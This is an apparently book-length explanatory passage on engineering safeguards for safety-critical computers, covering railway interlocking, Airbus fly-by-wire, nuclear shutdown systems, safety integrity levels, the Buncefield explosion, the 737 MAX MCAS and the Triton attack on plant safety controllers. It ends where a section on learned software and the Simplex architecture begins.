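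The outputs also have to be safe if a processor freezes. A patent for computer-controlled railway signalling in the European Patent Office's database describes one way to do this. A steady output from the computer, whether high or low, leaves the signal or points in the safe setting. To clear a signal, the computer has to keep switching its output between high and low, and a circuit converts that alternation into the power the equipment needs. If the program stops or a transistor sticks on, the output stays steady and cannot clear the signal.

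In *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems*, Shook (1986) defended using a single processor against the mainly European practice of using several. He also observed that the two approaches relied on similar main techniques for achieving safety.

About 600 of these interlockings were still in service in 2025, controlling more than 50,000 trackside modules. Their designers calculated that the equipment would run for about 2.5 years between failures, but it has averaged 10 years. This is good evidence of reliability, but nearly all of these failures stop trains instead of endangering them. A rough safety estimate needs a count of operating hours. If the 600 had each run for 25 years, they would have accumulated about 130 million hours. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, the counting rule for clean tests would support a dangerous failure rate below one in 28 million hours.

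This figure would apply to the shared program and hardware but not to the data, which engineers write separately for each junction. A mistake in one site's data can go unnoticed while 599 others work perfectly, so each set of data needs its own checks.

### Unlike computers in the A320

The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, was the first airliner in which digital computers electrically controlled all the control surfaces. The pilot moves a sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move the elevators, ailerons and spoilers. Sommerville (2004) points out in *Software Engineering Case Studies* that an aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on. These computers therefore have to keep working.

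In *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001), Briere, Favre and Traverse, three engineers who worked on the system, describe how Aerospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, dealt with this. Five computers share the work, and any one of them can fly the aircraft safely. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which Thomson-CSF built around a Motorola 68010 processor. The other three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), which a different manufacturing team built around an Intel 80186. The two types also have different specifications.

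Each computer has two channels. The command channel calculates an order for a control surface, and the monitor channel, with its own processor, power supply and program, calculates what the order should have been. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, relays disconnect the whole computer and another takes over. The system therefore uses four programs for a job that one could have done.

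Choosing the amount and the time requires the same compromise as setting a reactor's trip limits. Small differences between sensors will disconnect healthy computers if the settings are too tight, but a wrong order can reach the control surface if they are too loose. The designers checked that the aircraft could tolerate any error small or brief enough to escape detection. A monitor can also fail silently and leave its partner unmonitored, so each computer tests itself when the aircraft powers up, at least once a day.

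The designers separated the equipment physically as well. The computers are in three places, and some of the wires to the control surfaces run under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. If every computer fails, the pilots still have mechanical linkages to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. These are enough to keep the aircraft under control for a time. (On the later A380, Airbus replaced the linkages with a simple, separate electrical backup.)

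*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) reported more than 40 million flight hours for the A320 and its successors. It also described two incidents in which using two different types of computer had helped, because a common cause disabled every computer of one type and left the other type working. In one, the air conditioning failed on an A320 and both ELACs overheated, because a batch of them contained a component that did not meet its temperature specification. In the other, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers of an A340.

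Forty million hours without a catastrophic failure of the flight controls would support a failure rate below about one in 9 million hours. The regulators' target of one in a billion hours is more than a hundred times stricter, so they could not have relied on flying experience, especially in 1988. They apply the target only to physical faults, whose rates engineers can estimate by testing parts. For design mistakes, they require a demanding development process. Traverse and colleagues say there was no clear requirement to tolerate design faults, and that Airbus added the differently designed computers as further protection.

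The software also prevents accidents that a mechanical system could not. It stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft or overstressing its structure, even if he pulls the stick all the way back to avoid a collision. A switch cannot do this because the safe limit changes with speed, weight and flap position. Regulators comparing the A320 with older aircraft therefore had to weigh the new ways it could fail against the accidents it would prevent.

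### An update in 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a pilot command. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) lists 15 reported injuries. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depended on, and it ordered urgent changes to about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the fleet.

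The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the affected aircraft, except for short flights without passengers, until airlines had replaced or modified their ELACs. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updated the emergency order in July, describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. The agency warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without being commanded and overload the aircraft's structure. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness, so airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, or install another approved one.

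In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers, one participant found it astonishing that the designers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. The mathematics of testing makes this less surprising, because an old version's record does not automatically carry over to a new one. The dissimilar computers and mechanical linkages were also of limited use here, because they protect an aircraft whose computers have stopped, and this computer was still sending commands.

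The episode shows that a regulator that accepts software must also judge every change to it. It does not show that the A320's software is unsafe. Nobody died, the manufacturer identified a probable cause within a month, and the earlier version had a long record.

### Emergency stops

Factory codes took longer to allow software to handle a much simpler function, the emergency stop. For decades, they required the red button that halts a machine to be hardwired. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allowed only hardwired electromechanical components for stops that cut power immediately, and it ruled out any dependence on electronic logic or a communications network. Pressing the button opened a contact, which cut the current to a heavy-duty relay, and the relay disconnected the motor.

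The 2002 edition of the American code, NFPA 79, began to accept programmable controllers designed for safety work. In 2005 the international standard dropped its restriction for control systems that met the new standards for functional safety, the engineering of safeguards that have to act.

Unlike an ordinary industrial computer, a safety controller usually has two processors that compare results and switch the outputs off if they disagree. To check that it can still turn off each output, it interrupts the output for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for a connected motor to respond. It also keeps the safety program separate from the program that runs production. An independent body examines the design and certifies it for a particular level of risk.

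Manufacturers wanted the change because a modern production line may have dozens of buttons, gates and light beams, and hardwiring each one to stop only the nearby machines takes a lot of relay logic, which is easy to get wrong. A designer can instead write a program that stops one robot when somebody opens its gate and lets the rest continue. Even with the logic in software, two relays in series often still cut the power, and the controller checked that both had opened.

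### Darlington and Sizewell B

In the 1980s Ontario Hydro built the Darlington nuclear station near Toronto with two separate shutdown systems for each reactor. One dropped rods into the core and the other injected a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Canada required each system to be available at least 99.9% of the time. Earlier Canadian plants used mostly relays and analogue circuits to determine when to shut down, but Darlington used computers for this in both systems.

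The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, could not establish that the software was correct and asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. Parnas considered the programs too hard to understand from their documents and recommended an inspection based on tables. One team turned the requirements into tables that listed what the program should do for each combination of conditions. A second team, working only from the code, made tables of what the program did. A third team compared the two sets line by line, and a fourth audited the work.

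The inspection took many months and delayed a plant that had cost billions of dollars. The board accepted the software for operation in 1990 but had Ontario Hydro agree to rewrite it in a form easier to inspect and change, which the utility did over the following decade. Darlington is the strongest nuclear precedent for software because a regulator let computers control both shutdown systems. It also shows that checking software after it is written can take a large effort, even when the programs have a simple job, mainly comparing measurements with limits.

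Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which started up in 1995, has a computerised primary protection system and a hardwired secondary one that uses magnetic cores for its logic. Littlewood and Rushby had not yet proved their bound on the probability that such a pair fails, so the inspectors had to judge the primary system's code directly.

They did so with evidence that the developers had followed good practice at every stage, and with checks by people outside the development team. These people compared the code mathematically with its specification and confirmed that the code installed in the processors matched what the engineers had written. The owner first aimed to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands for the primary system, but eventually claimed 1 in 1,000 after a new analysis of the plant indicated that this would be enough.

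Whether the weaker claim for the software is acceptable depends on how often faults that require a shutdown occur. If such a fault occurs once in 1,000 years, a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 misses a shutdown once in a million years. If the fault occurs every year, the same system misses a shutdown once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. The hardwired secondary system therefore covers the more frequent faults, and its main purpose was to make the weaker claim for the software sufficient. If the secondary system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the two systems fail independently, the plant misses a shutdown after a yearly fault once in 10 million years.

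### A non-computerised backup for the EPR

EDF and AREVA, the developers of the French-designed EPR reactor, originally relied on two computer platforms. One ran the main protection system, and the other ran the ordinary controls and some safety functions. On November 2, 2009, the nuclear regulators of Britain, France and Finland said in a joint statement that the design did not meet the principle of independence, because the control and safety systems had too many complex connections. They reasoned that a safety system meant to deal with the failure of a control system should not fail along with it.

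British inspectors also questioned whether the two platforms were as reliable as the developers assumed. Their guidance treats a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands as about the lowest that anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system. If a safety argument needs 1 in 10 million for frequent faults, one such system falls short by a factor of 1,000. Adding a second computer-based system may not make up the difference, because separately written programs can share mistakes.

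EDF and AREVA agreed to add a protection system without computers and to simplify the connections. Britain approved the design in December 2012, and the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset include this backup. Finland's EPR also has a hardwired backup. France accepted its EPR at Flamanville without a backup like Britain's, based on further evidence about the two platforms. The three regulators had agreed on the fault in the design but accepted different remedies. Operating records could not settle the disagreement, because these systems almost never have to act.

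### Assuming that the software fails

A 1993 policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required applicants to assume that the digital protection system had failed just as an accident began, because of a mistake shared by its redundant channels, and to analyse what would happen to the plant. They could use realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones, because the NRC considered it unlikely that such a failure would coincide with an accident. If the plant could not withstand the accident without that system, it needed a diverse means of performing the same safety function or a different one.

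Under the policy, that backup could be analogue equipment, another computer, or an operator with enough time to act. It did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, provided the same mistake was unlikely to disable it. According to an NRC document, the commissioners accepted some of their staff's more detailed demands only as general guidance and left the question of whether they were practical to be decided case by case. But the policy did require displays and manual controls in the control room independent of the digital system.

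According to the American Nuclear Society's summary of its findings, a review committee judged the NRC's position on common-cause software failure correct. Plant owners objected that a second system of a different design was expensive, added equipment that could shut the plant down by mistake, and gave operators more to learn and maintain. They also argued that the expense kept plants running on ageing analogue equipment when digital replacements would have been more reliable. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), the NRC's staff partly agreed, writing that digital technology increases reliability and brings safety benefits.

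In that paper the staff proposed to let an applicant use a risk argument to avoid adding a diverse system. The applicant could show that a common-cause failure would pose too little risk to require one, or that other measures dealt with the failure adequately. But the staff would not accept a calculation that good design had made the failure rare. They did not think anyone had enough experience to estimate its probability, and the usual risk models did not represent software in enough detail to compare design techniques. An applicant had to use a bounding value, a deliberately pessimistic estimate, instead.

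For example, suppose that a certain event demands protection once in 10 years, that the bounding value for a common-cause failure is 1 in 1,000, and that operators and other equipment fail to prevent core damage 1 time in 100. The failure then adds

0.1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

a year to the risk of core damage, which is at the edge of what the NRC's general guidance on risk treats as a very small increase. The applicant can improve this result by giving operators better means to respond, but not by claiming that its programmers are unusually careful.

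The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted to apply the same kind of argument to the independent controls in the control room. The staff refused because without them, operators could not manually shut down the reaction, cool the core or isolate the containment building if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system. On May 25, 2023, the commissioners approved the new policy but softened this point. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows their addition, which lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design offers a commensurate level of safety.

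The 2023 policy is still the basis for reviews. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its reviewers follow, states that digital systems generally cannot be fully tested, except for a few with relatively simple designs. It also has reviewers consider whether a shared mistake could make equipment act when nothing is wrong.

In December 2025 the NRC proposed to put part of this into its regulations. *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would legally require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function, but would still leave the choice of method flexible. The comment period ended in February 2026, and in March the agency released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026).

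Larger changes may follow. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal of July 1, 2026, to rewrite much of the licensing process. The final version is due to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In its December notice, the NRC also warned that the wider review of its regulations, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, could further change the rules it was amending.

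### Safety integrity levels

Most industries have no regulator who can spend years on one program. They use IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, published between 1998 and 2000. The table below gives two ranges for each of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first is for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as a shutdown, and the second is for functions that act more often or continuously, such as speed control.

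| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

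A level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or relay that stops the hazard. Under the table, no single system can be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, however good it is.

To check whether the hardware meets the range, engineers calculate its probability of failure on demand from the failure rates of its parts and the time between tests. If a shutdown function has 0.006 hidden dangerous failures a year and technicians test it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about 0.006 × 1/2 = 0.003, which is in the range for SIL 2. With a test every five years, it rises to 0.015, and the same equipment meets only SIL 1.

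For software, the standard instead lists techniques for specifying, writing and testing the program at each level, and strongly recommends more of them at higher levels. A program therefore meets the requirements for SIL 3 because of how it was developed, and nobody has measured its failure probability at 1 in 1,000 or better. The techniques are sensible, but there is little evidence that a given set of them produces a given failure rate.

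The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The committee has been working on a third edition for several years. Standards for learned software have developed largely separately from IEC 61508.

### One vessel and one sensor

Chemical plants and refineries apply a companion standard, IEC 61511, whose second edition came out in 2016 and was amended in 2017. It limits how far owners can rely on an ordinary control system, the computer that keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. Unless that system meets the standard's requirements for safety equipment, its owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from using it as a safeguard. The owner also cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year.

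These limits matter in a layer-of-protection analysis, in which engineers start with an event that could cause an accident and multiply its frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard in turn. Take a pressure vessel whose control system lets the pressure rise too far 0.1 times a year. A relief valve, held shut by a spring, should open and release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. Without anything else, the vessel would burst

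0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001

times a year, or once in a thousand years. The company's target is 3 in a million a year, so it needs another safeguard with a failure probability of no more than

0.000003 / 0.001 = 0.003.

That is a SIL 2 function, for example a pressure sensor, a safety controller and a valve that shuts off the supply. The company might prefer to program an extra shutdown into a second, separate unit of the ordinary control system and claim that it fails only 3 times in 1,000. But the standard lets the company claim no better than 1 failure in 10 for ordinary controls, which would leave the vessel bursting about once in 10,000 years, more than 30 times the target rate.

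Now suppose that the company buys the SIL 2 controller and valve but saves money by connecting the controller to the pressure sensor that the control system already uses. Suppose also that 3 in 10 of the control system's failures happen because this sensor reads too low. In those cases the control system raises the pressure because it appears to be low, and the safety controller, which receives the same reading, does nothing. Only the relief valve is left:

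0.03 × 1/100 = 0.0003.

The other failures, 0.07 a year, still meet a working safety function and add only

0.07 × 1/100 × 0.003 = 0.0000021.

The total is about 0.0003 a year, 100 times the target. Across all the control system's failures, the safety function now fails on 30% of demands, too many to qualify even for SIL 1.

A better controller would make almost no difference, because the vessel would still burst 0.0003 times a year even if the controller and its valve never failed. Even a sensor responsible for 1 in 300 of the control system's failures would alone cause as many bursts as the target allows. The company needs a second sensor and must check what the two share, since two sensors on the same narrow pipe will both misread if the pipe blocks. The relief valve doesn't depend on a sensor because the pressure pushes directly on its disc. A certificate for the controller would not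 reveal the mistake, because the certifying body examined only the controller, not how the company connected it.

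## How hardware safeguards are bypassed, neglected and attacked, 2005–2026

The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield, north of London, in December 2005 had a separate sensor to protect it, as standards such as IEC 61511 encourage, but the depot's staff had unknowingly left the sensor disabled. Other hardware safeguards have failed because designers let software override them, and attackers have tried to disable some over a network.

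### Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the level on a control room screen and was set to trigger alarms at three successively higher levels. An independent switch, set above all three, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm.

According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major hazard sites, petrol began flowing into the tank at 6:50 pm on December 10. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the reading stayed flat while the level kept rising. All three alarms depended on the gauge, and none sounded. The petrol rose past the high-level switch, which did not respond, and at 5:37 it began to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour had spread about 360 metres across by the time somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. This started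 the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were hurt but nobody died, and the regulators think the harm could have been worse if the industrial estate next door had been busy, but it was early on a Sunday.

The high-level switch had a weight that hung inside the tank. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved and operated a contact. A lever on the outside let technicians operate the same contact without filling the tank. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch.

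The lever had a lowered position because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels as well, and lowering the lever tested that function. This position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the lowered position or was free to fall into it.

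The switch had its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the flow, and no program could alter it. Such independence keeps one failure from causing another, but it does not show whether a safeguard works. The tests did not show this either, because raising the lever proved that the contact and alarm circuit worked, but a technician could then disable the switch by letting go of the lever. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes that the switch worked in maintenance tests, while operating staff said it did not work.

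The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called Motherwell, but nobody established why it stuck. They did not record the faults in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. An engineer who assumed that the level control failed once in ten years, a typical figure in a layer-of-protection analysis, would have been wrong by a factor of 500. (Most of these faults did not endanger the tank, because someone noticed the stuck gauge or the tank was not close to full.)

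A software check could have warned the operators, since two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first spill. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading stayed still while fuel was flowing in, but the version at Buncefield lacked this check. Its screen had a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

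According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge attributed the failings more to slackness and complacency than to cost cutting. TAV later added a pin that protects the interlock by stopping the lever from going below the horizontal.

### The control column of the 737 MAX

Nobody meant to disable the switch at Buncefield, but engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately let software override an existing safeguard because the safeguard would have stopped a new function from working.

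An airliner's horizontal stabiliser tilts to "trim" the aircraft, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The pilot or a computer commands an electric motor to move it. If the motor runs when it shouldn't and pushes the nose down, the pilot naturally pulls the column back. On earlier Boeing airliners, this movement operated an interlock, a switch that stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on a specialist aviation blog, traces the principle back to the 707 and says that moving the column was enough to stop a runaway motor.

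The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some steep manoeuvres the column did not resist the pilot's pull as much as regulations required. Boeing added a function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the flight control computer. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too large, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. But a pilot in such a manoeuvre is already pulling the column back, which would make the switch cut off nose-down trim. Boeing therefore designed MCAS to override the switch (Satcom Guru, *Connecting Dots from Command to Action*, 2019).

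The interlock and the new function required opposite results from the same column position, so that position no longer showed whether a command was proper or a runaway. The computer needed other information to tell the two apart, and MCAS took it from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, found that relying on one sensor made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor".

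On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. In both accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

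The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had done so. The team's findings, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describe what Boeing relied on after overriding the interlock. MCAS did not compare sensors, and no limit on its authority kept the effects of a failure small. The main protection was the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have moved

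4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. But Boeing had raised the limit for one MCAS command to 2.5 degrees during development, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation. A complete command took about 9 seconds, so a pilot who needed 10 seconds faced more than twice the assumed movement. MCAS could then start again. Boeing had concluded that several false commands were no worse than one, on the assumption that the crew would correct the trim after each of them.

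JATR found no studies that supported the assumed response times. Under official guidance, these times were meant for test pilots who know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

Boeing's safety analysis did not correct the mistake. AirInsight reproduces the Indonesian finding that Boeing rated an unintended MCAS command as "Major". Only the two higher ratings, "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic", would have required an analysis of how individual parts fail, which could have identified the dependence on one sensor. Satcom Guru argues that overriding the column switch alone justified a "Hazardous" rating. JATR also found that Boeing had not updated its safety assessment after extending MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speeds the critical case.

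Pilots could still stop the motor with a pair of hardware cutout switches between their seats. On earlier models, one switch disconnected the pilots' electric trim and the other disconnected the autopilot's, but Boeing changed this on the MAX. The switches kept the motor from moving the stabiliser further but did not correct the trim, so a crew that used them before correcting it had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. JATR warned that the force this takes increases with speed and with the size of the trim error.

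After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column. In its review of the corrected aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim as the first safety issues.

The corrections are mostly software, so the accidents are not evidence that only hardware could have made MCAS safe. The original program did what its designers had asked for, and a few more requirements would have made it far less dangerous. But the column switch had protected earlier aircraft against runaways from many causes, including causes that nobody had thought of, and Boeing replaced it with an assumption about how fast pilots react. (Uber also gave priority to new software when it disabled the factory-fitted emergency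 braking in a self-driving test car.)

### A safety controller with its key in the wrong position

In 2017 attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers of an industrial plant in the Middle East. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says that the malware, known as Triton, reached a workstation that engineers used for the plant's Triconex safety system, made by Schneider Electric. The malware did not need a flaw in the controllers, because the plant had reportedly left their physical key switch in the "program" position. In the "run" position, the controllers would not have accepted a new program. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, adds that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice. The safety system detected a mistake in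 the malware and stopped the process, which exposed the intrusion.

An attack undermines calculations that multiply failure probabilities. In the pressure vessel example, a safety function that failed 3 times in 1,000 was good enough because its failures would rarely coincide with high pressure. An attacker who controls both computers can make them coincide by disabling the safety function and then raising the pressure. The chance that the safety function fails is then practically 1, regardless of its certified failure rate. The relief valve would still open 99 times in 100, because its spring can't be controlled by a computer.

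The key was meant to give the safety controller some of the same protection. A key switch is an interlock if turning the key physically breaks the path by which a new program reaches the controller's memory. If the controller's software instead reads the key's position and decides whether to accept the program, the switch is a software check, which altered software could ignore. Either kind would probably have prevented this attempt if someone had turned the key.

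The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later addressed this neglect by advising plants to remove the key, lock it away, and have operators' screens display an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. Schneider Electric also advised customers to isolate their safety controllers from the rest of the plant's network.

### Protections that no message can change

American energy agencies have since promoted a broader response called cyber-informed engineering. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) published a national strategy for it at the direction of Congress. Designers start with the damage an attacker could do and try to make the worst outcomes physically impossible or less severe before adding security software.

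Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Workbook Workshop* presents the method as a list of principles, each with a question for the design team. The first principle covers the consequences that a system must prevent. The second, "engineered controls", covers ways to reduce the avenues for attack or the resulting damage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes these controls as deterministic, meaning that the same conditions always produce the same result.

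The relief valve is one example. Another is a pump too weak to burst the pipe it feeds, even at full speed. An attacker who takes over the plant's computers can run the pump at the wrong time but cannot make it stronger. A mechanical stop on a valve, or a timer relay that keeps a motor from restarting too soon, limits an attacker in the same way.

These limits are harder to change than limits in a program, which take minutes to edit. If the plant's owner later wants more output, somebody has to replace the pump. Fixed limits also prevent only harm that requires exceeding them. An attacker could still ruin a batch of medicine by heating it to the wrong temperature if the equipment must reach that temperature for other products. The department says that industry now leads the practice and that it is beginning to change how engineers design energy systems. This claim about adoption does not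 establish how much damage the method has prevented.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although its staff had to approve the transfer on separate hardware devices. The devices did not display what the signers were actually approving, so they provided no independent check on the transaction.

### Perrow, Sagan and the Fermi 1 reactor

Some scholars doubt that adding safeguards reliably makes a dangerous system safer. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. Every safety device adds parts, and therefore more possible interactions.

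In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that adding redundancy to improve nuclear security can backfire. Adding guards at a nuclear plant, for example, also adds insiders who could help a thief, and each guard may watch less carefully because others are watching too. In an article on nuclear weapons in *The American Scholar*, he extends the warning to layers of safety devices and checks on personnel.

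The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan gives their argument some support. Liquid sodium cooled its core. It entered at the bottom of the vessel, where a cone-shaped guide helped turn the flow upwards. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that, late in construction, the builders covered the guide with plates of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than the steel beneath. If the coolant stopped and the core melted, the plates were supposed to protect the guide so that it could spread out the molten fuel, making another chain reaction less likely.

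On October 5, 1966, as operators slowly raised the power, they found that the control rods were further out than normal and that several fuel assemblies were unusually hot. Radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. Fuel had melted in two assemblies. The cause was a zirconium plate that was meant to limit the effects of a meltdown. It had broken loose, and the flow of sodium had carried it to the bottom of the core, where it blocked 97% of the coolant to those assemblies, according to Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer. (The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* says two plates came loose.)

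A safeguard does more harm than good if it causes more accidents than it prevents, assuming the accidents are equally bad. A second safeguard that prevents one accident in 10,000 years, like the simple channel in the earlier example of false alarms, must therefore have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one. Safeguards against very rare events, such as the zirconium plates, have to meet the strictest limit because they prevent so few accidents.

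Unlike most interlocks, however, the plates at Fermi 1 sat in the coolant the whole time the reactor was running, so a loose one could do damage at any moment. When a magnet that releases a control rod breaks, or a switch in a power line does, the result is usually nothing worse than an unnecessary shutdown. The blockage was also simple enough to foresee. Touran's lessons are to keep out of the core any parts that can break off, to shape coolant inlets so that they are hard to block, and to install instruments that detect a blockage early. The accident is therefore a good reason to examine what each added safeguard can do to the rest of the machine, but weak evidence that such accidents are unavoidable.

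Another objection to safeguards is that they make people complacent. If a working safeguard stops 99 of every 100 dangerous events, people would have to cause more than 100 times as many before it left them worse off, and few people become that careless. But if the safeguard has failed and nobody knows, any extra carelessness leads to more accidents.

Buncefield was close to this second case. Its gauge was unreliable and its high-level switch was disabled, and the regulators found that each fault made the depot depend more on the other device. Supervisors controlled the filling by waiting for alarms, and occasionally let the level rise past the highest alarm on the gauge. One supervisor, though, had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Safeguards can also hide problems elsewhere, as the Therac-20's fuses hid a software error.

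### Tests, logs and machines that refuse to start

The usual reply to Perrow and Sagan is that owners can check whether a safeguard still works. The most common method is the proof test, in which technicians trigger the safeguard on a regular schedule, but the test can leave the safeguard disabled.

Take the annually tested shutdown function from the SIL 2 example, with its failure probability of 0.003. Now suppose that technicians leave it disabled after 1 test in 100, and that nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.01, for a total of

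0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013,

which moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Testing every month instead reduces the first number to 0.00025 but leaves the second unchanged, because the function is still disabled 1% of the time. The total is about 0.0103, still outside the range for SIL 2. Past a certain point, owners gain more by making the test harder to get wrong, as TAV did with its pin, than by testing more often. A test should also include as much of the safeguard as possible. Lifting the weight at Buncefield would have tested a part of the switch that raising the lever did not.

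A bypass log records who disabled a safeguard, why, and when it must be working again. By the first week of April 2004, people at Buncefield knew that the previous high-level switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the depot kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until July 1. Those 12 weeks alone made the switch unavailable for 23% of the year, too much even for SIL 1, which permits at most 10%. Another busy petrol tank was used without a working switch for at least nine months. A log would have shown these periods, but it would have helped only if managers with the authority to take a tank out of use had read it. The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it properly. An automatic alarm, like the one recommended for the key switch after Triton, does not depend on anyone remembering to make an entry.

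The strongest remedy is a machine that cannot run unless its safeguard is ready. The microwave oven's monitor switch does this for some faults by blowing the fuse. At Buncefield, engineers could have wired the inlet valve to open only while the test lever was horizontal. A lever in the wrong position would then have stopped deliveries within minutes, and staff would have had to find out why. The corrected MCAS applies the same rule to a single function by not acting when the two sensors disagree. This is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. In a limited simulator session, JATR's members noted no unsafe conditions when they flew tight, high-speed turns with it switched off.

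When a safeguard keeps a machine from starting, the owner has a reason to repair it but also a reason to bypass it, especially if it often reports faults that don't exist. A worker who loses an hour's production to a faulty switch may connect a wire across its terminals. Designers can make this harder by requiring the switch to open and close once in every cycle, so that a permanently closed contact also stops the machine.

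## Vehicles and robots run by learned software, 1996–2026

Nobody can yet inspect learned software thoroughly enough to show that it has no dangerous faults. Engineers can still use it in a vehicle or robot, without proving it safe, by adding a simpler program that can override it. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known method in the 1990s, originally for ordinary programs that owners needed to update without stopping their machines.

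### The Simplex architecture

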